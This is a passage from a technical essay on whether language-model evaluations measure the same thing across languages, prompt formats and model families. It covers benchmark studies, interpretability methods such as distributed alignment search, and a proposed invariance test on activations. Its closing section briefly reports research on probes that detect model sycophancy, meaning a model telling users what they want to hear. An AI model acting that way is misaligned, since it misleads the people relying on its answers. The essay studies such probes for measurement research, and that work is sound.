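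Evaluators who have many models may still have too little independent evidence. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used 1,000 open models from a public leaderboard. Only 869 of them were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of base model family and size. Models that share a base model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them provide far less independent evidence than a thousand unrelated test takers.

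### Human tests given to language models

Researchers have often given language models personality and intelligence tests designed for people and reported humanlike scores. Sühr and colleagues object that this assumes invariance between people and models, which needs evidence. Similar averages are particularly weak evidence of it. On one personality inventory with answers from 1 to 5, human trait averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Some items are reversed, so agreeing with them lowers the score, and a model that gives every item the same answer can also score in the middle of the scale.

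One example is the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the whole 60-item inventory to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%, and the statement had no loading above 0.3 on any other trait. They also had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to those every time.

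This comparison treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people. The runs differ only because the model's word choice is partly random, so it is not very surprising that they don't vary the way human personalities do. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is disputable, and report that they also failed to find invariance when they varied the model's answers in other ways, such as by assigning it personas.

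A study of many different models avoids the problem. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five inventory, which measures five broad personality traits, to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Invariance therefore already fails at the configural level, so comparing loadings or averages with those of humans would make little sense.

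Models that imitate particular people do somewhat better. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real respondents and had them answer as those people would. One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the expected grouping of items into five traits no matter how much information it received. But no comparison between people and their simulated versions reached metric invariance, and the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is connected to its trait, differed significantly for more than half of the items.

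### Comparing models with one another

Benchmarks designed for AI systems don't require us to assume that a test made for people also works for models, but they still compare models that were trained differently. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with many more on law than on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that a developer could raise a model's score by training it on legal questions, and that it would be absurd to say this raised its general intelligence. They conclude that we cannot assume invariance between models.

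Paquin and Jain report DIF between model families on MMLU, which supports this concern. Their main analysis, however, compares groups of questions rather than groups of models. They asked which features of a question's text predict its difficulty, and whether the same features matter in science and mathematics as in other subjects. Questions that mention many names and other specific entities were harder in science and mathematics, but not in other subjects. Of the nine features, this was the only one for which the difference remained under their strictest test. They add that a difference between kinds of questions does not prove that abilities are incomparable between models.

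### Translated benchmarks

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, come closest to the translator's problem. Two of them also wrote *On the Measure of a Model*, which defends the performance standard. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 math word problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in 7 languages. All the models were open and had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so much larger models might behave differently.

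They estimated the item parameters separately in each language and compared the rankings. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, and it equals 1 if they are identical. The results for MGSM were as follows:

| Parameter | Kendall's W | Average rank correlation between two languages |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.544 | 0.498 |
| Guessing | 0.408 | 0.349 |
| Discrimination | 0.185 | 0.103 |

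Eleven unrelated rankings would produce a W of about 0.09 on average, so the discrimination rankings hardly agree across languages. Noisy estimates do not explain this, because when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two random halves and estimated discrimination in each half in the same language, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.61 on average.

Difficulty carries over much better than discrimination, but a correlation of 0.5 is still only moderate. It was 0.72 between German and Russian and 0.19 between French and Telugu. The result for discrimination is more serious because discrimination corresponds to the loadings, which psychometricians test before the intercepts. Comparing intercepts has no clear meaning unless the loadings match.

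Dhar and colleagues then looked for individual items whose difficulty shifted between languages. They used the 63 MGSM items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, put English and each other language on a common scale, and tested the remaining 187 items. On average, 48.3% of these were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difference between the languages. The share ranged from 34% to 63% and was highest for Swahili and Telugu. On Global MMLU the average was 31.8%, and Swahili again had the highest share, at 69%. Among the items that shifted on either benchmark, the probability of a correct answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points.

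These figures depend on the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose from the same data because their ranks were stable. Having a stable rank is not quite the same as having equal difficulty. If none of the anchors shifted, the MGSM result means that about 36% of all 250 items did. The test also uses the one-parameter model, which assumes equal discrimination, so some of the apparent shifts in difficulty may be shifts in discrimination. They could not test discrimination the same way because they found no set of items stable enough to serve as anchors.

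The difficulty rankings on Global MMLU agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, which Dhar and colleagues attribute to the more universal content of scientific questions. But science, technology and mathematics also had the highest share of items with DIF, at 45.1%, compared with 23.5% in the humanities. Rankings can apparently agree even when many items show DIF, so someone who checked only the rankings would have missed many of these items.

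Even so, the order of the models was fairly robust. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the items using difficulty estimates from one language, then checked whether those items ranked new models in the same order as the full benchmark in another language. The typical rank correlation was 0.949 on MGSM and 0.877 on Global MMLU. When they also selected items for discrimination, the correlation on Global MMLU fell to 0.777. Many items can therefore shift without much effect on how the models rank, because the shifts partly cancel out.

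### Prompt formats as groups

There are many more prompt formats to compare than languages, because formats can differ in features such as the wording of the instructions, the order of the answer options and the symbols that label them. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues collected models' answers to benchmark questions under thousands of such variations. The University of Washington dissertation *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026) uses these data and treats each combination of prompt features as a group, which gives 6,005 groups for five open models.

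Fitting a separate statistical model to each group and comparing the results, as is usually done, is impractical with so many groups. The dissertation's method, PrismEval, instead estimates one effect for each prompt feature, such as the order of the options, and then estimates what these effects leave unexplained for each task. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were much more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks had shifts that the general effects did not explain, and the dissertation attributes these shifts to ambiguity in the tasks.

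This pattern is more encouraging than the one for translations, since general effects are easier to correct than hundreds of separate ones. But the dissertation emphasizes that a prompt can make both the tasks harder and the model less capable. If a format lowers success on every task, the answers alone do not determine how much of the drop comes from harder tasks and how much from a less capable model. This is the zero-point problem again, and separating the two effects requires a further assumption. Five models are also a small sample from which to conclude how language models in general respond to prompts.

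### Does a valid comparison require invariance?

Some psychometricians argue that an average difference between groups can be meaningful without exact invariance. Exact invariance means that no item is relatively easier for one group than for another, which is almost never true of real tests. A drug trial can report an average effect even if the drug helps some patients more than others, and a test can likewise report an average difference between groups even if the difference varies from item to item. Invariance would guarantee that the result does not depend on which items are chosen, but this guarantee is unnecessary if everyone uses the same fixed test.

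The usual remedies for items that shift between groups are also questionable. An item may shift because the groups really differ in part of what the test is supposed to measure, in which case removing it makes the test worse. Partial invariance works well only if a few items shift a lot and the rest do not shift at all. If most items shift a little, other methods are more appropriate, but a short test does not contain enough information to tell the two situations apart.

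Welzel and colleagues object in *Against the mainstream* that tests of invariance can fail merely because the groups' averages are far apart on a scale with fixed endpoints. The same could happen on a benchmark where one group of models answers almost every item correctly. An item with a success rate of 50% has a variance of 0.25, but at 98% the variance is only about 0.02, leaving little for a linear factor model to explain. Item response models are less vulnerable to this because their curves flatten near the ends.

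In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues argue that several central arguments in earlier work by Welzel and colleagues are conceptually and statistically wrong. One disagreement is about what a score is. In a reflective model, the trait causes the answers, as ability causes correct solutions. In a formative model, the score is an index built from the answers, like a measure of living standards that combines income, housing and education. The parts of an index need not have a common cause, so we have no reason to expect them to behave alike in every group. Welzel and colleagues regard their measures of cultural values as formative, but Meuleman and colleagues reject this.

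In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt takes a position between them, that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of combined scores. This seems right for language models as well. A simple count is enough to show which model solves more of these 250 problems in Swahili. The average performance that *On the Measure of a Model* calls generality is the same kind of summary and does not need invariance either.

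A claim that a model has the same mathematical ability in Swahili as in English is reflective, because it means that one ability explains the answers in both languages. The argument from fixed tests does not help here either, because a generalization claim is about inputs outside the test, so it matters whether the result would hold with different items. For such claims, the shifts Dhar and colleagues found are a problem, even though the ranking of the models barely changes.

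Invariance is not sufficient for these claims. A test could measure arithmetic in English and reading comprehension in Swahili and still happen to have the same loadings and intercepts in both. When invariance fails, the standard results do not show why. Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, suggest that this may be one reason so few researchers test for it. Sühr and colleagues note that AI researchers have an advantage because they can change a model's input, training data or parameters and observe what happens to its answers. They can also test its activations for the same levels of invariance.

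## The view that a shared mechanism must be shown, and the doubt that one can be identified

Claiming that a model generalizes requires a reason to expect it to keep succeeding on untested inputs. Testing a representative sample provides one, but only for the kind of inputs sampled. People who hold the mechanism view look for a different reason. If one internal process produced the right answers in every tested condition, and the same process will handle a new input, then the new answer should be right as long as the process works there. For example, someone who knows whether a network adds by carrying digits or by looking up sums in a table can tell in advance whether it will solve 100 + 5.

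In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) trace work of this kind to the hypothesis that generalization arises from shared computation. They define understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. They mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Someone who knows this can predict that such a model will have trouble with a fish in the sea, even if it did well on the test photographs.

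Researchers can examine a mechanism on only a finite number of inputs, so a supporter of the performance standard may ask what they gain by doing so. Finding a carry in a thousand sums does not prove that the network will carry in the next one. The argument from mechanism therefore needs two further assumptions about untested inputs, that they engage the same mechanism and that the mechanism gives the right result for them. These assumptions are more specific than "the model will go on succeeding", and researchers can investigate them separately. In Llama's calendar arithmetic, for example, the addition was often right even when the final answer was wrong.

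### Right answers for unintended reasons

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that benchmark studies almost always report accuracy alone. In the essay, which is based on a keynote lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, she asks AI researchers to test for consistency, robustness, generalization and mechanism as well.

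One of its cases is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. An official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine, and he could perform even when his trainer was absent. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping. More sums of the same kind would not have revealed this, because Hans would have passed. Pfungst needed a guess about how Hans produced his answers to know which conditions to change.

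Supporters of the performance standard can claim this case too, since Pfungst never examined the horse's internal processes. But it weakens the idea that breadth of performance is enough to show general ability. Hans also appeared to read clocks and identify composers, and each additional subject made the wrong explanation seem more plausible.

Mitchell and her colleagues looked for something similar in language models with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about basic concepts such as inside and outside. The solver sees examples of colored grids before and after a change, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When people produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received the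 colors as numbers, and some of their unintended rules depended on properties of those numbers, so those rules would presumably fail if someone numbered the colors differently.

A rule that a model states is still just behavior. Mitchell reports that the models' rules almost always matched the grids they produced, whether right or wrong, and takes this as evidence that the rules helped produce the grids. But a model could also produce a grid without using the rule, then find a rule that describes it. Mitchell calls stated rules a first approximation to an explanation, which seems fair.

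### Exactness at inference

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, propose a much stricter standard. They argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data, and that an approximation fitted to the data is not enough, however accurate.

Their simplest example is a network that learns the curve x². Networks with ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, can only produce graphs made of connected straight pieces. When Rocha and colleagues trained one with ten units on values of x from −1 to 4, its error reached 0.27 even inside that range. More data helps the network place its bends better, but a finite number of straight pieces can't match the curve exactly. Outside the range, the network extends its last piece indefinitely. A line that leaves the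 curve at x = 4 with the correct slope of 8 reaches 64 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. The same kind of network can extrapolate a straight line well if its training data are diverse enough, because it can represent a straight line exactly.

The criterion depends on whether a system relies on a fitted approximation when it answers, not on how it found its rule during training. Answers need not be discrete, since a calculation with probabilities can be exact. Rounding a fitted network's output to yes or no does not make the network exact. In a system with several parts, an answer is subject to the limits of every fitted part used to produce it, but not to those of other parts.

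This explains failures of extrapolation well, but it is too strict as a definition of generalization. An approximation whose error stays tolerable well beyond the training data has generalized over that range. It is also unclear how to apply the criterion to translation, where nobody can write down the generating process and compare it with the model's. Rocha and colleagues believe the usual architectures achieve exactness only where people have built in the right structure. The small transformers that learned addition with carrying may be a counterexample, at least for numbers of the lengths researchers studied.

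Requiring exactness is also different from requiring a shared mechanism. A network that extended every curve as a straight line would use one mechanism in all conditions but get nearly all distant points wrong.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

To test for a shared mechanism, researchers first need evidence that a model carries out some particular step at all. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the standard test with a network that has only two hidden neurons. It decides whether two statements are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neurons compute

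h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It is right for all four possible inputs.

The hypothesis is that the network stores whether each statement is true and then combines the two values. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores whether the first statement is true. She runs a base input, (false, true), and a source input, (true, true). She then reruns the base input with h₁ set to its value from the source input, 0.60 instead of −0.34. If she is right, the network should now answer as if both statements were true. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

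The hypothesis is correct, but she looked in the wrong place. Each neuron mixes information about both statements, and the first statement is stored along a slanted direction, u = (0.94, 0.34). A distributed interchange intervention swaps the component along such a direction:

h* = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base) u

Since u has length 1, u·h measures how far the activation h extends along u. The formula replaces the base's component along u with the source's and leaves the base's perpendicular component unchanged. Here the base's component along u is 0 and the source's is 1, so the new activation is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). Its coordinates now sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

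In a larger network, nobody knows the right direction in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. The researcher writes down an algorithm, chooses pairs of base and source inputs, and computes what the algorithm would output for each base input if one of its variables had the value from the source input. She then keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the direction until the swaps produce those outputs as often as possible. The share of swaps that have the predicted effect is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The full method can swap several directions at once by rotating the activations, exchanging some of the rotated coordinates and rotating back. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the researcher normally has to search for the right number of directions by hand.

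Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that sees four objects and decides whether the first two match each other just as the last two do. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true", while (A, B, C, C) is "false". Three algorithms give the right answer every time, but they store different things along the way. For a network with 16 neurons per layer, the accuracies with the largest swaps were:

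| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object came first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing would score about 0.50, so the first layer seems to compute whether the pairs match and not to pass on the identity of the first object for later use. Testing the network's ordinary answers could not have shown this, because all three algorithms give the same answers. However, the table reports the best of three runs on the pairs used for training, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

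Even a perfect score can be misleading about what a model stores. Geiger and colleagues also examined BERT, an older language model, on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found directions that seemed to store, with 100% accuracy, whether the first word implies the second. When they split these directions further, one part that stored the first word and another that stored the second accounted for nearly all of the effect. BERT had apparently stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. This matters for new words, because a model that stores only the words still has to compute how they are related.

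DAS can also fail to find what a researcher expects. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in two versions of a model that solved four-digit problems. On 64 new pairs of problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the exact predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. These results are evidence against the proposed location of the carry, though the model may store it elsewhere or in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

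### How much a circuit explains

For a whole circuit, rather than a single stored variable, the usual test is faithfulness. A common formula for it is

(M_circuit − M_empty) / (M_full − M_empty),

where M is a measure of performance for the circuit alone, for the model with everything disabled, and for the full model. If the full model is 90% accurate, the disabled one 10% and the circuit alone 82%, faithfulness is 72/80, or 0.9. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses a simpler rule, under which a circuit implements a task if it retains nearly the full model's accuracy.

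The same paper adds that a circuit faithful for a task is also faithful for any subset of its prompts, up to the same tolerance. That does not follow if faithfulness is measured by an average such as accuracy. If 2% of the prompts are in Swahili, a circuit can fail on all of them and lose at most two percentage points overall. A claim about several conditions therefore requires high faithfulness in each of them.

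The score also depends on how researchers disable parts of the model, since they can set activations to zero, to an average, or to values from other inputs. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tests combinations of seven such analytic choices and cites earlier work in which seemingly trivial changes had large effects on faithfulness.

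### One function in many coordinate systems

Sceptics have a more basic worry about reading anything from activations. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) considers a layer with activations h, which the next layer multiplies by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output Wh unchanged, because D⁻¹ undoes D.

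With weights of (1, 1), the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce outputs of 2 and 0. The activations are at right angles, so their cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two directions align, is 0. Tripling the first coordinate and dividing its weight by three leaves the outputs unchanged, but the activations become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.8. Psychometricians know a one-dimensional version of this problem, since a hidden trait has no natural unit.

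Cain made such changes in trained image classifiers. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same while cosine similarities changed by 0.13 on average. The overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbors before and after was 0.72, which means that about eight of the ten stayed the same. Cain takes it to mean that 28% of the neighbors changed, but the measure counts each replacement twice. In a second network, a stronger transformation changed the nearest neighbor of more than a third of the images.

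Transformers allow less freedom in their middle layers because they normalize activations by their overall size, which a general matrix D would change. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, explains that models with the common RMSNorm can absorb any rotation or reflection, while models with the older LayerNorm can absorb only some. Rotations and reflections preserve angles, so cosine similarity is safer in those layers than Cain's experiments suggest. It is less safe at the final layer, especially between models. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models always give the same output scores, then under standard conditions one model's final activations equal an invertible linear map of the other's plus a shift, and the map may stretch as well as rotate.

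Even rotations can change the results of methods that treat each coordinate separately. One such method is parallel analysis, which psychometricians use to decide how many factors a questionnaire measures. It shuffles the answers to each item and keeps only the factors that stand out from the shuffled data. Unlike questionnaire items, a network's coordinates are not fixed. In a controlled comparison, Karasan found that rotating the activations changed the number of components the method kept in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, although the models' functions were the same. When the method was used to judge whether a text contained the evidence for an answer, a typical rotation changed about a quarter of the decisions, while repeating the analysis with different random shuffles changed none.

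The natural reply is to use quantities that the transformation does not change. Karasan's alternative scores, which do not depend on rotation, stayed the same and separated the two kinds of text about equally well. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Cosine similarities after whitening no longer depend on D, but they do depend on the inputs the researcher used to measure the variation.

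Linear probes also still work, because a probe can undo D just as the later weights do. But Lee and Kondor show that a simple probe limited to a few coordinates can succeed in one coordinate system and fail in another. Every interchange intervention has a matching swap in the new coordinates with the same effect on the output. If D stretches the activations, however, that swap may no longer preserve the components perpendicular to the swapped direction, so a search limited to rotations could miss it.

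### Several circuits for one behavior

Behavior leaves more than coordinates undetermined. For small networks trained on logical functions, researchers can list every possible explanation and check each one. Makou and colleagues recount that researchers who did this found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched one network under intervention.

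Some of this variety is real redundancy. Language models can have backup attention heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, and Llama-2 7B has parallel pathways that produce the same answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

Redundancy makes predictions about untested inputs riskier. Suppose a model has one circuit that adds with carrying and another that recalls memorized sums, and either is enough for the tested problems. A researcher who finds only the first will expect the model to succeed on larger numbers, while one who finds only the second will expect it to fail. Both circuits have perfect faithfulness on the tested problems, and the model's performance on larger numbers depends on how it combines them when they disagree.

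The alternatives may also be less different than they look, as with Makou and colleagues' circuits for rare and common tokens. But *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to check each case. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts some ambiguity in order to compare mechanisms at an abstract level, where one interpretation can have many implementations. It still insists on limits to how an interpretation may be matched to a circuit, because without them any circuit with superfluous parts would count as equivalent to any other.

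### Alignment maps that fit anything

A rotation is only one way to look for an algorithm's variables in a network's activations. A researcher could use a more flexible map, perhaps another neural network, as long as she can run it in reverse after the swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily flexible, any algorithm that gives the right outputs matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that activations still contain all the information about the input and that each possible output has some activation that produces it. The map can then in effect identify which base and source the researcher combined, and turn the result into an activation that produces whatever the algorithm requires. In that case, the map performs the computation that the researcher meant to attribute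 to the network.

This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to solve the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. With linear maps, accuracy followed the model's progress more closely.

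*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations, and that researchers have to justify the class. To justify linear maps, it cites successful studies of arithmetic, factual recall and game playing, among other tasks. It also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Choosing the class resembles choosing anchor items in psychometrics, which also rests on an assumption that researchers cannot fully check against the data.

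A second safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. A third is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. Geiger and colleagues did this and found that even rotations could raise interchange accuracy above chance if the random network was much larger than its input, because the search had so many directions to choose from.

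Linear maps and new inputs still don't rule out every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (+1) but has no connections to later layers. Another direction controls whether the model continues with "is" or "are". Suppose its value is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. The two values are then (−1, −0.5) after "The man next to the counter" and (1, −0.5) after "The woman next to the counter".

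Suppose we now swap the component along the line halfway between the two directions. The sentences differ by 2 in gender and 0 in number, so the swap adds half the gender difference, or 1, to both values of the man's sentence. The sentence moves to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The swap has connected a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

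The model's ordinary behavior refutes the hypothesis here, since it writes "is" after both sentences. A false match would be harder to notice if the hypothesis agreed with the model's normal answers. Such a match could also pass a test on new sentences, because the gender neuron would separate those too. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS finds such features in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Splitting a direction into parts, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT, might expose some of them, if one part separates the inputs without affecting the output and the other affects the output without separating the inputs.

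### Stating the assumptions

These tests support causal conclusions only under certain assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes DAS as a test of whether a hypothesis reproduces a network's behavior under a specified set of interventions. It also points out that a method's guarantee of recovering a unique feature does not show that the model uses that feature in its computation.

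Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers rarely make such assumptions explicit. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these counts do not show how common the problem is. A larger audit also found no such section in 30 papers, but it adds little because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues. A causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs, so the argument does not depend on the counts.

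One proposal is that researchers state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible counterexample for each, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. Two typical assumptions for experiments that replace activations are that the components studied include every relevant pathway and that the replacement does not activate a normally dormant one.

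The claim that Llama adds months and plain numbers with one mechanism is about how the model normally works. If Feucht and colleagues' transplants activated a pathway that is dormant when Llama answers questions about months, their result would show that the model can use one adder for both tasks, but not that it normally does.

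## How invariance tests could be applied to activations

Suppose a researcher gives a language model the same addition problems in digits ("47 + 38") and in words ("forty-seven plus thirty-eight"). She knows which problems require carrying a one, so she can record the model's activations and check whether they represent the carry in the same way in both formats, much as a psychometrician checks whether an exam item relates to ability in the same way in two groups.

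Nobody seems to have published a full protocol for applying invariance tests to activations within one model. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) wrote that researchers cannot apply measurement invariance methods directly to neural networks because they rely on statistical techniques such as confirmatory factor analysis. Quiroga and colleagues instead measured how much a network's activations change when an image is rotated, shifted or rescaled.

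Mechanistic Validity, a framework for evaluating claims about circuits, comes closer. Its *measurement theory* page names the configural, metric and scalar levels, but it uses them to compare one model with another, and it calls full testing "a substantial undertaking". As a substitute, it recommends running the same method on an untrained copy of each model and subtracting the result. This corrects for unequal intercepts but not for unequal loadings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes invariance tests in its template for planning studies, but they apply to models' questionnaire answers.

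The procedure below is therefore a proposal. Most of its steps are tests that researchers already use, arranged in the order that psychometricians follow.

### Replacing the trait with a known variable

Psychometricians have to infer a person's ability from her answers. The researcher with the addition problems is in a better position, because she can work out from each problem whether it requires a carry. Let z be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. At one site in the network, meaning one layer and one token position, the proposed model of the activations h is

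h = a + z·d + e,

where each condition has its own a and d. The offset a is the average activation for problems without a carry. The direction d is the difference that a carry makes to this average. The noise e contains everything else about the problem, such as the size of the numbers. The parts correspond to those of the linear factor model as follows:

| Psychometrics | Activations |
|---|---|
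| Group | Condition, such as a format |
| Test taker | Input |
| Item | One coordinate of the activations |
| Trait | Task variable z |
| Intercept | Offset a |
| Loading | Direction d |

Since the researcher knows z, she can use ordinary regression instead of factor analysis, which answers Quiroga and colleagues' objection. When z has only two values, regression amounts to subtracting one average from another. She also doesn't have to choose a unit and a zero point for the trait, so she needs no anchor items.

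The formula assumes that one direction can describe the effect of z. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) checked a similar assumption for another variable, whether an answer to a medical question is correct. A probe based only on the difference between two averages did as well as a trained linear classifier, and a small neural network did hardly any better. A variable with more values, such as the last digit of a sum, would probably need several directions.

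### Three levels for one variable

Configural invariance would mean that the model encodes z at the same site and in the same number of dimensions in every condition. To test this, the researcher trains separate probes for digits and words at each layer and position, then checks where they succeed on new problems. To count dimensions, she can remove the direction that a probe found and see whether a new probe still works. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports such a test for probes that detect when a model is making something up. A single direction contained most of the signal, and detection fell to chance without it.

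At the metric level, d must also be the same in every condition. The scalar level adds the requirement that the offset's component along d be the same. The full offsets will almost never match, because the model has to represent somewhere whether a problem is in digits or words, but a difference at right angles to d does not affect a probe that measures activations along d. Psychometricians apply a stricter test, requiring each item's intercept to be the same in every group.

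In this example, the metric level holds and the scalar level fails. Suppose that d is the same for both formats, and consider only the component of the activations along d. For digits, this component averages 0 without a carry and 2 with one. For words, it averages 1.5 without a carry and 3.5 with one. The component is normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and half of the problems in each format require a carry. A probe trained on digits has its threshold at 1, halfway between the two digit averages.

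| | Digits | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Average without a carry | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average with a carry | 2 | 3.5 |
| Accuracy with the threshold at 1 | 98% | 58% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Best threshold | 1 | 2.5 |

On word problems, the probe detects almost every carry, but it also falsely detects one in 84% of the problems without carries, because their average score is one standard deviation above the threshold. Its AUROC is unaffected, since a problem with a carry still almost always scores higher than one without. Moving the threshold to 2.5 brings accuracy back to 98%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the model represents carrying differently in word problems. Looking only at AUROC would hide the fact that the probe is nearly useless on them without a new threshold.

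Failure at the metric level looks different. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how well a probe from one condition works in another after the researcher has recentered it there, which removes any difference in offset. The share of errors is approximately

Φ(−(L / 2σ) · cos θ),

where L is the distance between the two averages in the new condition, σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the probe's direction, and θ is the angle between the directions in the two conditions. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With the numbers from the example, L / 2σ is 2. If the directions are identical, the cosine is 1 and the probe is wrong 2.3% of the time, as it was on digits. With a cosine of 0.5 it is wrong 16% of the time, and at a right angle it is guessing.

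Neuroscientists already use both measures. They call the cosine "parallelism" and a probe's success in a new condition "cross-condition generalization performance." The psychometric sequence also separates direction from offset. A researcher should report how well a probe transfers both with its original threshold and after recentering, because the two results can be as far apart as 58% and 98%.

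The researcher also has to compare conditions at exactly the same point in the network. Yang and colleagues prove that common nonlinear functions weaken the alignment of directions, so the cosine similarity between two directions can be higher just before a nonlinear step than just after it.

### Failures in language models

Language models show something close to the shift in the example. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes probes that distinguish kinds of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on prompts with an assigned persona did no better than chance on prompts without one. The persona instructions had shifted all the activations by about the same amount, regardless of the kind of sycophancy. Standardizing the activations in each condition by that condition's own mean and standard deviation made the same probes work. For three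 kinds of sycophancy, their F1 scores at layer 22, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.72 and 0.95.

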